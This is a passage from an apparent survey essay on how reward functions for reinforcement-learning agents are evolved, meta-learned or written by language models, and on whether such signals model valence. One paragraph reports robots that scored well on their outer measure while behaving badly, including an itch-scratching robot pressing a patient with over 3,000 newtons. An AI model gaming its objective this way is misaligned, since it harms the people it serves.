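In a final test, a population that had never encountered coins began with a coin weight of 0.001. The weight stayed near zero when useless coins appeared, but when vitamins appeared instead, it reached the maximum after about 15,000 seconds, and the creatures spread out over the area where vitamins fell. The method can thus activate an unused reward, but only if the designer has already included a weight for it. Bailey considers adding new weights when something surprising appears, but does not settle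 how a creature would recognise which things need one.

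## Learning the reward function by gradient descent

Bailey's mothers changed a reward weight by a fixed step in each generation, and Kanagawa and Doya's agents mutated theirs at random. In both cases, only the lives of later agents revealed whether a change had helped. A *meta-gradient* estimates this in advance. It is the derivative of an agent's later fitness with respect to the parameters of its reward function, taken through the agent's own learning updates. A program can then move all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises fitness. (Strictly speaking this is gradient ascent, but most software carries it out as descent on the negative of fitness.)

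### Differentiating through an update

In an invented example, an agent comes to a fork. The path on the right leads to food worth 1 unit of fitness, and the path on the left leads to nothing. The agent turns right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the only number that learning changes. Every newborn starts with θ = 0, so it turns right half the time. Turning right earns a reward of η, an inherited number, and the food itself earns no reward.

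The agent learns first. Its expected reward is ηp, and the derivative of this with respect to θ is ηp(1 − p), or η/4 at birth. With a learning rate of 4, one update gives

θ′ = 0 + 4 × η/4 = η

The updated agent then returns to the fork. Its expected fitness F is its new probability of turning right, p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). Finally, the outer loop applies the chain rule:

dF/dη = dF/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The first factor is the effect of the policy on fitness, which is p′(1 − p′). The second is the effect of the reward on what the agent learned, which is 1 in this case.

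If η starts at 0, the agent learns nothing and the derivative is 0.25. With an outer step size of 4, η rises to 1, and the next newborn turns right 73% of the time after one update. The derivative is now 0.197, so η rises to 1.79, and the newborn after that turns right 86% of the time after one update. Every newborn still starts with θ = 0, but a larger η makes it learn more from a single update.

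If the food were on the left, the first derivative would be −0.25, and η would become a punishment for turning right. If the food were on a random side in each life, the two derivatives would cancel on average and η would stay at 0. A fixed reward for turning right would not help there, but a reward that depended on where the agent had already found food still could.

### Looking one update ahead

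Sorg had used gradients to tune rewards for agents that plan. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) derived a meta-gradient for agents that learn and applied it to neural networks that play Atari games from screen images. Each agent learned from the game score plus a learned reward, while the outer loop adjusted the learned reward to raise only the game score. The method reused the game it had just recorded, weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, to avoid playing a second game after every update.

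In these 2018 experiments, agents with a learned reward did better on all 15 games tested than agents trained on the score alone. The margin was more than 10% on nine games, on a scale set by human scores. Agents with a learned reward also did better on 13 games than agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison favours the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues searched for its best settings on each game but kept the standard settings for the agents without it.

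They also tested five simulated bodies that learn to move, and delivered the task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped in four cases and hurt performance in the fifth, a four-legged "ant". When the agents trained on the learned reward alone, three of the five did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have replaced the task reward, because it does not reward moving forward.

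### A reward function with a memory

This method changed the reward during one agent's training on one task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the setup of the boxes world, where agents inherit only a reward function. A life consists of many *episodes*, which are short attempts that each begin from a fresh starting position. The agent keeps what it learns from one episode to the next, but it starts each new life with a new random policy and a task drawn from a distribution of tasks.

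The outer loop maximises the *lifetime return*, the discounted sum of task rewards over all the episodes of an agent's life. The agent learns only from the inherited reward, which it tries to maximise within each episode.

The reward function is a recurrent neural network, with an internal memory that updates at every step. Its input is the agent's history so far, including states, actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. Unlike Batali and Grundy's evaluation networks, which had no access to fitness when evaluating states, this network receives the task reward directly. It therefore only has to learn how to turn that information into a better learning signal, rather than also learn what is good for the agent.

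An exact meta-gradient would require differentiating through every policy update in a life, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through five at a time and estimate the rest with a *lifetime value function*, a second recurrent network that predicts how much task reward the remaining life will bring:

G ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(h)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the next n task rewards, γ is the discount factor, and V(h) is the prediction from the history h after those n steps. This prediction matters when an agent tries an unfamiliar object that turns out to be worth −0.8. The episode ends badly, but the agent now has a reason to avoid the object in later episodes, and V(h) can include the benefit of avoiding it.

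"Lifetime" is a slight exaggeration because the outer discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. A few hundred steps cover most of a lifetime in the test world with the shortest lifetimes, but only a small part of one in the other three.

### Four small worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each of four grid worlds, in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. They used 200,000 outer updates per function and averaged each update over 64 lives running in parallel.

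| World | Length of a life | What varies | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps | Place of a hidden goal, new in each life | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps | Values of objects A, B and C, new in each life | Trying A and C, then keeping to the better one |
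| Key-Box | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | Values of three boxes in each life, positions in each episode | Fetching the key that opens the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Keeping to the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

They compared agents that had this reward with agents that learned from the task reward, either alone or with one of two standard exploration bonuses. One bonus was larger for states the agent had rarely visited, and the other for outcomes it had predicted badly. All results were averages of 30 runs. Agents with the learned reward learned faster. This is not surprising, since the other agents inherited no knowledge from earlier lives, and it is less informative than the content of the learned reward.

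In Empty Rooms, the learned reward for visiting new places disappeared once the agent had found the goal, while both standard exploration bonuses kept drawing the agent away from it. The outer loop produced this reward without being designed to favour novelty. The goal never moves within a life, so exploring after finding it is wasted, whereas the bird that hunted a moving worm needed a reward for novelty all its life.

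In Random ABC, the value of A is drawn evenly from −1 to 1 in each life, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5. Always taking C would earn 0.25 per episode on average. A strategy that Zheng and colleagues designed by hand, which tries A, then C, and then repeats the better of the two, would average 0.385. Agents with the learned reward came close to this. In one example, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The learned reward favoured A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again from the third. It discouraged B throughout, because B had never had a positive value in any life.

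The agent's policy has no memory, so it could not have tracked which objects the agent had tried. The reward network did, and its outputs changed as a result. This makes the earlier division between an inherited reward and a learned value function less clear, because agents inherit the network's connections, but what the network rewards at a given moment also depends on experience.

Key-Box has more than 3 billion states. Picking up the key gives no task reward, and agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box. The learned reward led agents to the key first, because every training lifetime had required it. It resembles the reward for opening boxes that Singh and colleagues found by exhaustive search, but with gradient descent nobody had to list the candidate rewards.

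In the last world, A was worth 1 and C −1 until the first swap, and B was always worth −0.5. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for taking the object that was still best became negative. The agent chose more randomly and recovered quickly once the values had changed. The learned reward could change before each swap because swaps came at regular intervals in every life.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A reward network given only the current step did much worse, as expected, since every world required some memory of earlier events. Replacing the lifetime return with the return from a single episode made results worse in every world except Empty Rooms. In Empty Rooms, a search can bring reward within the same episode, whereas trying an unknown object may bring reward only in later episodes.

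### Inheriting goals or inheriting behaviour

An outer loop can also pass on behaviour. Zheng and colleagues tested two such methods. MAML gives each new agent starting connections that a few updates can adapt to its task, and RL² gives it a recurrent network that learns through its memory. Agents using either method performed well from the start of their lives, while agents with the learned reward began by acting randomly and had to learn how to move around. The learned reward eventually did better than MAML and about as well as RL², but RL² did better over the whole lifetime.

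The order changed when the researchers altered the agents' actions, swapping left with right and up with down in a version of Random ABC. Agents with inherited behaviour did poorly because their habits now took them the wrong way. Agents with the learned reward still learned to reach the right objects, because the reward depended on where they arrived rather than on which action took them there. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning instead of the learning method used in training the reward.

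This is direct evidence for one explanation of why selection would favour an inherited reward over inherited behaviour. The reward can remain useful when bodies or ways of learning change, although each life starts slowly. Booth and colleagues found that reward functions rank differently for different learners, but this does not contradict the explanation, because a reward can be useful to a new learner without being the best one for it. However, Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of transfer only in Random ABC, where the reward function needed to do little more than indicate one of three objects.

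### What a gradient needs and selection does not

Selection uses only how well agents did, while a meta-gradient also uses the steps by which they learned. At the fork, suppose selection compares agents with η = 0.1 and η = −0.1 on a single trip after learning. They find the food 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, so it takes about 800 lives of each kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. A meta-gradient method can instead use agents with η = 0. Each trip gives an estimate of the derivative of the success rate with respect to η, which is 0.5 if the agent turns right and 0 if it turns left, and four trips are enough to meet the same standard. Larger mutations reduce this advantage, since comparing agents with η = 1 and η = −1 takes only about eight lives of each kind.

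Gradient descent has the greatest advantage over selection when the reward function has many parameters, because one recorded life gives a derivative for each parameter, while selection gets a single fitness score for the whole set. This allowed Zheng and colleagues to train a reward network with a memory, whereas the earlier exhaustive search was limited to a few parameters.

However, the outer loop needs access to the learner's updates, which must vary smoothly with the reward. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) notes that most such research considers only components with a differentiable influence on the policy. The 2018 formula also requires the derivative of the agent's action probabilities, which a Q-learner that always takes the highest-rated action doesn't provide. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a simplified update that needs only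 records of what the agent did, so it works with any learner.

Gradient ascent also climbs from the starting reward function, so it can stop at one of the local peaks that Dabney and Barto found. No known biological process records each learning update in an animal's life and calculates how a different reward would have changed the outcome. Meta-gradients therefore provide good evidence about which rewards help a learner, but not about how a population would evolve them.

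### Evolved points in capture the flag

Selection can also work with large neural networks if the reward function is simple. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. Agents saw only the screen and the points they received for game events.

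A five-minute game has 4,500 steps for each agent but only one result, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Each agent therefore had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, being tagged, or seeing a teammate score. From time to time, the program estimated which of two agents was more likely to beat the other. The weaker one could copy the stronger one's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight or learning setting had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. Unlike newborns in the boxes world, the copying agent started with everything the other had learned.

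The weights changed over 450,000 training games. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started high and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents score both doubled. Agents also defended their own base more towards the end. A likely reason is that beginners first have to learn what to do with a flag, whereas skilled agents face opponents who are good at taking theirs.

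By 2018, the agents were winning more often than strong human players. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans, and two professional game testers won only 25% of games even after 12 hours of practice. Agents that learned from the game's standard points levelled off below the level of strong human players. The evolved rewards don't explain all of that difference, because the best agents also had a more elaborate memory.

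The standard points also gave nothing for bad events such as being tagged, while the evolved rewards could punish them. Jaderberg and colleagues had chosen the sign of every weight at the start, and a 20% change can never turn a reward into a punishment. Evolution therefore determined only how good or bad each event was, after the designers had decided which events were good and which were bad. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, mutations could change the sign too.

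### Learning the whole learning rule

A reward function influences an agent only through a fixed learning rule, but an outer loop can change that rule too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier example, used meta-learning to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger version. A neural network called the meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should update its policy and predictions. The meta-network starts out random, and a meta-gradient adjusts it to improve the performance of hundreds of agents that learn with it in parallel in different environments. The agents also make predictions that have no meaning at first. Some of these come to indicate upcoming large rewards, and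 others how random the agent's future choices will be.

The first version of the rule was learned from 57 Atari games, and the second from 103 environments in total. In 2025, the discovered rules matched or outperformed the best hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games they had not been trained on. The second version was tested on three new games, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

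The outer loop does not change these agents' rewards, which come from their environments. The experiment therefore shows how much an outer loop can improve learning without changing what counts as good. A discovered rule is also harder to interpret than a reward function. At the fork, the sign of η shows what the agent will learn to do, but no single number in the meta-network has such a clear meaning.

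### Reward functions written by language models

Since 2023, many engineers have used language models to write reward functions as computer code. *Eureka* (2023) describes the basic loop. A language model reads the task description and the code of the simulated environment, then writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent with each one and scores the agents by a separate measure of success. It then gives the language model the best candidate and a written summary of how training went, and asks for improved versions. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

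The measure of success serves as fitness, and the learners never receive it. The loop needs no derivatives, but each round takes a lot of computation. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that thousands of learning updates follow every request to the language model.

More recent systems use a language model in place of random mutation. *EvoNav* (2026) has the model revise a reward template for robot navigation, which includes a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a reward for getting closer. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three roles. One proposes unusual rewards, another makes cautious improvements, and a third combines two successful reward functions. The system keeps the five best reward functions for later rounds.

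Chang and colleagues report results from October 2026 on six simulated robot tasks. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the result with a reward only for success and 1 is the result with the human-written reward. Chang's system averaged 2.49 and Eureka averaged 1.46. More than half of the 2.49 comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward did very badly. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13, so the rewards written by language models still beat the human-written ones, but by much less.

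*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems under the same conditions and traces the approach back to Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search. In one round on a button-pressing task, an agent trained with Eureka's best candidate reward function succeeded 89% of the time, while one trained with its worst never succeeded. Most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped.

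Some trained robots scored well on the outer loop's measure but behaved badly, because the measure left out things the designers cared about. Two of the researchers watched the robots and judged how natural their movements were. Nine of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid scored above 75% of the maximum, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

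Language models also differ from mutation because they have learned from large amounts of human writing and code. When one proposes a penalty for collisions, it already has information about why collisions are bad. Its success shows that a well-informed search can find useful rewards quickly, but is little evidence of how long an uninformed search would take. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of search to learning rules, prompting the model to invent an entirely new one.

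## When selection does without an internal reward

In nearly all the experiments so far, the outer loop could adjust an internal learning signal because the experimenters had built one into the agent. Populations can also adapt when useful behaviour becomes inborn or when agents evolve to learn from information other than reward.

### Twenty genes and one good network

The classic simulation of the Baldwin effect has no reward function. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, gave each agent a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene of 1 means the connection is present, 0 means it is absent, and ? means it is set by learning. Only one of the roughly one million possible networks raises fitness. For simplicity, we can suppose it is the one with all 20 connections.

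*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation, which has 1,000 agents. At the start, half of all genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each agent has up to 1,000 tries in its life to find the good network. On each try it sets its ? connections at random, and it stops if it succeeds. Agents that succeed sooner are more likely to become parents, and they pass on their genes but not the connection settings they found.

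Without learning, an agent with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, and Hinton and Nowlan's populations never found the good network. When agents can learn, one with ten correct genes and ten ?s succeeds within 1,000 tries about 62% of the time, and one with 11 correct genes and nine ?s about 86% of the time. Each additional correct gene therefore raises fitness, so selection can accumulate them one at a time. A single 0 makes success impossible, and the 0s disappear within about 20 generations. By then about 55% of the genes are 1 and 45% are ?, and these shares no longer change.

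Hinton and Nowlan attribute the remaining ?s to weak selection. An agent with three ?s needs eight tries on average, so making one more connection inborn saves only four tries out of 1,000. This explains why the last few ?s persist, but at 45% an average agent still has nine. Nine ?s take 512 tries on average, and fixing one would halve that, a much larger saving. Another likely cause is that the population descends from a few early successes. If those ancestors all had a ? in the same place, none of their descendants can have a 1 there, because breeding only reshuffles existing genes.

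The agents still need a way to tell when they have succeeded. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, and that some traits now inborn in an animal may once have been goals for its ancestors. On this account, an internal evaluation comes first and matters less as behaviour becomes inborn. The evaluation can then decay through shielding, which Ackley and Littman saw in their long-lived population.

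Learned behaviour does not always become inborn, however. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks evolved for 4,000 generations learned a task in 148 passes through their training data, while unevolved networks needed 1,597. But *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) describes evolved programs that worked with a separate learner, which started afresh each generation. Their performance before learning never caught up with their performance after it, whereas programs that evolved without a learner became competent on their own. Perhaps the learner was so reliable that a program gained nothing by doing the whole task itself. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, every extra try an agent needs makes it less likely to become a parent.

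Large populations can adapt without reward or learning. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million squares. Each agent inherits a slightly mutated copy of its parent's network, which has no memory and never changes during life. No program scores the agents, which survive and reproduce by collecting water, energy and biomass. They evolved long trips inland for resources, foraging by sight, and killing other agents for what they carried. These behaviours appeared more reliably in larger worlds. Agents in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) also evolved without rewards, and they adapted during their lives although their connections stayed fixed. Both studies show that adaptation doesn't require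 an internal reward, but neither allowed one to evolve, so they don't show that evolution would select against it.

### Agents that stop learning from reward

*Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that could evolve to learn either from reward or from other information. An agent starts each attempt on a plane, at a distance of 1 from a target. It takes ten steps of at most 0.1 each, then gets a reward of 1 minus the remaining distance. It sees where the target is relative to itself, but its view is rotated by an angle that differs from life to life, so it can't be born knowing which way to move. It has 50 attempts to learn this, each with the target in a new direction.

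The agent receives one reward value per attempt but gets information from its view at every step. If the agent moves east, the target should shift west relative to it. If the target appears to shift south instead, the view is off by a quarter turn, which the agent could in principle discover from that one step.

The agents could learn in two ways. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed their connections according to the reward. They could also learn through *neuromodulation*, in which activity in one part of the network changes the connections in another part. The neuromodulation had no access to the reward or to the agent's estimate of future reward. Populations of 100 agents evolved for 1,500 generations, and an agent's fitness was its average reward over all 50 attempts.

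To measure how much agents relied on reward, Arnold and colleagues retested the best agent of each generation with one way of learning switched off. In the run they analysed most closely, learning from reward appeared in generation 3. Neuromodulation began to help in generation 5, but did not help on its own. From about generation 10, agents could learn something without reward, and after about generation 100, switching off reward learning made less and less difference. By the end, reward no longer changed any connections, apart from occasional small blips. All five runs followed a similar course.

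| Agents | Learning |
|---|---|
| Reward learning, no evolution | High scores only after more than 3,000 attempts |
| Evolved with reward learning only | About 0.7 after 50 attempts |
| Evolved with both, but only one number could drive neuromodulation | About 0.75 after 50 attempts |
| Evolved with both | Above 0.9 within 5 attempts |
| Evolved with neuromodulation only | No useful learning in 1,500 generations |

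Agents from early generations set off in random directions on their first attempt. Later ones all set off in a similar direction and then curved towards the target, as if using their first steps to test how their view was rotated.

Arnold and colleagues argue that learning from reward has to evolve first because it requires no knowledge of the task. An agent only has to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. To learn from the way a target shifts, an agent needs a network that can already use such shifts as information, and it has to move in ways that produce them. Random mutation is unlikely to supply both at once. If agents already learn from reward, a mutation that adds a little information from another source can make their learning slightly better or worse, and selection keeps the improvements. This resembles the Baldwin effect, except that a faster way of learning becomes inborn rather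 than the learned behaviour.

The failure of neuromodulation alone supports this account less strongly than it seems to. About half of the mutations to existing connections were guided by what the parent had learned. Some moved a child's starting connections towards those its parent had learned, and others trained the child's neuromodulation to reproduce the effects of the parent's learning. The children therefore inherited some of their parents' learning, which does not happen in the Baldwin effect. Populations with neuromodulation alone had no successful learning to copy, so they lacked both this help and the reward. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that guided mutations are biologically implausible and plan to test random ones.

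The design also made it easier for reward to disappear. Neuromodulation couldn't use the reward, so any learning that moved to neuromodulation happened without it. A brain that can combine reward and neuromodulation might keep using reward for longer. The reward was the same as fitness, so selection could change how much agents relied on it but not what it rewarded.

As evidence that animals learn this way, Arnold and colleagues cite rats that learn their way around a maze before it contains any food. They also cite rats that fall ill after drinking and associate the illness with the taste of the water rather than the accompanying sights and sounds. The maze is the better example because illness is itself a punishment. The second case therefore shows that other information can direct learning from reward, without showing that it can replace reward.

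### A reward that counts genes

Reward can also remain and simply match fitness. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward to do this. At every step, agent i receives

r = Σ k(i, j)

where the sum runs over all living agents j, including i itself, and k(i, j) is the fraction of genes that i and j share. An agent living alongside two relatives that each share half its genes receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will live on, with later copies counting for less.

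In the simpler of two worlds, five families compete for food on a grid, and all members of a family have the same single gene. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then began to reproduce, and violence within families rose. Next they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family at this stage, that family shrank.

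Abrantes and colleagues compared these agents with others that did not learn during life and whose networks evolved according to family size. The learning agents had larger populations and longer lives. When the best families of both kinds shared a world, the non-learning families quickly died out.

Agents can therefore adapt well with a reward that doesn't diverge from fitness. But the experiment doesn't show that this reward is the best one, because the researchers compared it with an evolutionary method and not with a range of other rewards. They say that it always favours fitness but may not be optimal. To speed up training, they sometimes rewarded agents for how much food their relatives had collected instead. Families went through the same four stages with either reward, but their progress was slower and less even when the reward was the gene count. A family that feeds badly takes time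 to lose members, so a reward based on food falls sooner. This fits Sorg's argument that a bounded agent can do better with a reward other than fitness.

These agents were also less limited than most, because each family's policy kept improving through the lives of all its members, whereas an animal has to learn within one life. In this respect they were closer to the unlimited agent, which doesn't need any other reward. Abrantes and colleagues say that the gene count has to come from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation.

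Abrantes and colleagues also suggest that evolved rewards might never settle when other agents learn and evolve too. As those agents change their behaviour, they alter what raises an agent's fitness, and therefore which reward function is best. A proxy such as a liking for food may then always be out of date, while a reward that counts genes stays correct.

### Two robots and an unhelpful reflex

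Selection can also weaken priorities a designer built in. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, simulated two small wheeled robots (e-pucks) that search an arena for food they can detect only by driving over it. Fitness is the share of a 60-second trial that the robots spend on the food.

In one version, an inborn routine for exploring, an inborn reflex for avoiding obstacles, or an evolved network controls the wheels. A mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, a brain region involved in choosing actions, selects among them using weighted inputs, including an obstacle detector and two internal quantities labelled fear and hunger. Hunger rises with time and falls when the agent is on the food, while fear only decreases. In three runs, the weights started close to values set by hand and evolved together with the network.

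| Effect of the weight | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles trigger avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacles favour the evolved network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hunger triggers exploration | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

These determine which behaviour takes control. They are not reward weights, since nothing in the robots learns from reward. The results therefore show how selection acts on an inborn priority, not on a punishment for collisions.

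Montes-Gonzalez attributes the changes to the social nature of the task. The avoidance reflex treats the other robot as an obstacle even when both should be on the food, and the inborn routines interrupt the network's search. Robots with the evolved weights spent 36% of the time on the food, compared with 26% for robots with hand-set weights and the same two routines. Robots that used only the network spent 59%. Fitness also included no penalty for collisions, so avoidance brought little benefit. If collisions had damaged the robots, selection might have kept the reflex strong.

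Three runs are few for judging whether the numbers change consistently. If each of the mechanism's 17 evolving numbers were equally likely to rise or fall in each run, about four would move in the same direction in all three by chance. The stronger evidence is that all the changes in the table give more control to the network, which performed better alone.

The robots could also signal to each other, and in some runs they evolved a signal that effectively meant the sender was on the food. When Montes-Gonzalez gave them a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared by generation 90. Similarly, reward fell out of use in Arnold and colleagues' agents when they had better information from elsewhere, although reward was a signal within each agent rather than between agents.

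### Stability, length of life and the cost of errors

Biologists commonly hold that constant surroundings favour fixed responses and changing ones favour learning. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, object that a strict division between learned and innate behaviour ignores how the two may interact as they evolve.

*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina, 2023) directly varies how stable the environment is. Its simplest agent predicts the value of foods made of several ingredients, then receives the true value plus some noise. During the agent's life, the ingredients switch at random between two sets of values. The agent starts with estimates halfway between the two sets, and selection determines how strongly the feedback changes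 them.

The evolved learning rate was higher when the two sets differed more and lower when the feedback was noisier. It fell to about zero when the sets were similar and the feedback was very noisy, so agents kept their inborn estimates for life. It was low when switches were rare, rose as they became more frequent, and fell back to zero when they came too fast to follow. Change therefore favours learning from reward only if the feedback is reliable and the change is slow enough. In agents that had to move around to find food, the learning rate again rose with the difference between the sets, but it fell without first rising as switching became more frequent.

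A stable world does not guarantee inborn behaviour either. Batali and Grundy's three worlds never changed, yet learning reliably helped in only one of them. Hinton and Nowlan's world was also constant, and learning was essential there because the inborn solution was so hard to find.

The role of stability in learning without reward is an inference. In Arnold and colleagues' task, the angle of the view varied between lives but the way to discover it stayed the same, so a specialised learning method could become inborn. They did not test what happens if that method stops working. If it did, an agent that had lost its ability to learn from reward would presumably do badly, since it would have no general method to fall back on.

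In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) had an agent choose repeatedly between a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one whose average payoff differs from life to life. Across lives, this average follows a bell curve centred on −1. They varied the number of choices in a life, the curve's spread and the noise in each payoff.

Suppose the spread is 1 and a single try reveals the risky option's average exactly. The try loses 1 on average. The risky option turns out to be better than the safe one in 16% of lives, and averaged over all lives, knowing its average adds 0.083 to the payoff of each later choice. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if more than 12 choices remain. If the spread is 0.5, a good risky option is so rare that about 236 choices must remain. For shorter lives, the best strategy is an inborn preference for the safe option, even though some agents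 would have gained from learning.

Networks trained by an outer loop behaved as this theory predicts. Near the boundary between the two strategies, some of 1,000 networks trained under the same conditions never explored and others learned, so chance can decide which strategy a population ends up with. In a small maze, networks trained for lives of 10 steps walked straight to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those trained for 50 steps searched for a larger one that moved between lives. All these networks received their latest reward as an input, so the experiments compare inborn behaviour with learning from reward. Arnold and colleagues never varied the length of life, but a short life should give a method that needs five attempts its greatest advantage over one that needs thousands.

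The harm done by errors is the least tested of these conditions. Lange and Sprekeler kept the average loss from a first try at 1. In the example above, an injury that added 1 to that loss would double the number of remaining choices needed, from about 12 to about 24. More harmful errors should therefore favour inborn caution, provided the population survives long enough to evolve it. If errors do almost no harm, selection may not shape rewards at all, as in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds with plentiful food. Griffioen and colleagues varied the harm done by poison, but where it was greater, their population without learning died out too soon to test the prediction about caution.

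## Whether an evolved reward signal models valence

When selection keeps a reward signal, the signal serves many of the functions that people attribute to valence. In the boxes world, for example, the best reward function put eating and opening a box on one scale. The rewards also determined what the agent learned and served as a proxy for a fitness score that it never received. Tomasik (2014) similarly describes valence in animals as the brain's currency of value in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*

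Tomasik also expects the size of a reward to roughly match the event's effect on fitness. The simulations only partly support this. The reward function for the bird that could not see its worm weighted novelty far more than eating, and Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherited a positive weight for poison in most runs. An evolved reward function is a proxy for fitness in the sense that agents do well by learning from it, even if some of its weights are poor estimates of benefit or harm.

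But ranking events and steering behaviour may not be enough for valence. A person can prefer to file a tax return on time without enjoying it. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a paper on language models, argues that current tests do too little to separate valence from preferences and judgements of value. It also describes a "specificity problem": a great many programs have valence if its role is defined loosely, but a definition that includes every human detail may exclude everything except humans. The right level of detail may depend on why someone is asking.

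### Liking, wanting and learning

Kanagawa and Doya use a more detailed scheme from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, who argued that the brain's reward system has three separate components: liking, wanting and learning. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, liking corresponds to the inherited reward function, wanting to the learned policy, and learning to the way an agent updates its value estimates. When an agent eats, its food weight determines how much it "likes" the meal, and its policy determines how strongly it pursues the next one.

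Tomasik had suggested a similar division, but linked learning to the *temporal difference error*, the amount by which an outcome differs from what the agent expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent has left, r is the reward it received, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of the state it reached. Short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ, because once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, the burst comes at the cue rather than at the food. But people get more pleasure from eating than from the cue, so Tomasik assigns pleasure to r rather than δ.

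People with addictions can go on wanting a drug for years without liking it. Kanagawa and Doya's agents have no process that would sustain this gap between wanting and liking. Only the reward function trains the policy, so as long as an agent keeps learning, what it pursues moves closer to what the function rewards. The simulation can therefore model how a liking for food evolves, but it models compulsion poorly.

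### Suffering as an error signal

In *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"*, Hyvärinen (2024) builds a theory of suffering from the same quantities. Its central idea is *frustration*, which in a reinforcement learner is the expected reward minus the obtained reward, or zero if the agent got at least what it expected. An agent with an even chance of getting ten pieces of chocolate or none expects five, so if it gets none, its frustration is five.

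Bad news can also frustrate an agent before any reward is due. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a chapter of the book, gives the example of a cleaning robot that is heading to a dusty room and finds the door locked. The robot did not expect any reward then, but its estimate of future reward drops, so δ is negative. Hyvärinen defines a *threat* as the prediction of a frustration that is large and likely enough, so only an agent that can feel frustrated can feel threatened.

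In this theory, total frustration is the product of four factors: the perceived loss, the agent's certainty about it, the attention the agent gives it, and how often the agent perceives or replays it. Most of the simulated agents have only the first factor. Ackley and Littman's agents may also have the last, since they rehearse each lesson up to 20 times. Hyvärinen argues that such replay helps a learner that changes only slightly with each repetition, but also repeats the suffering.

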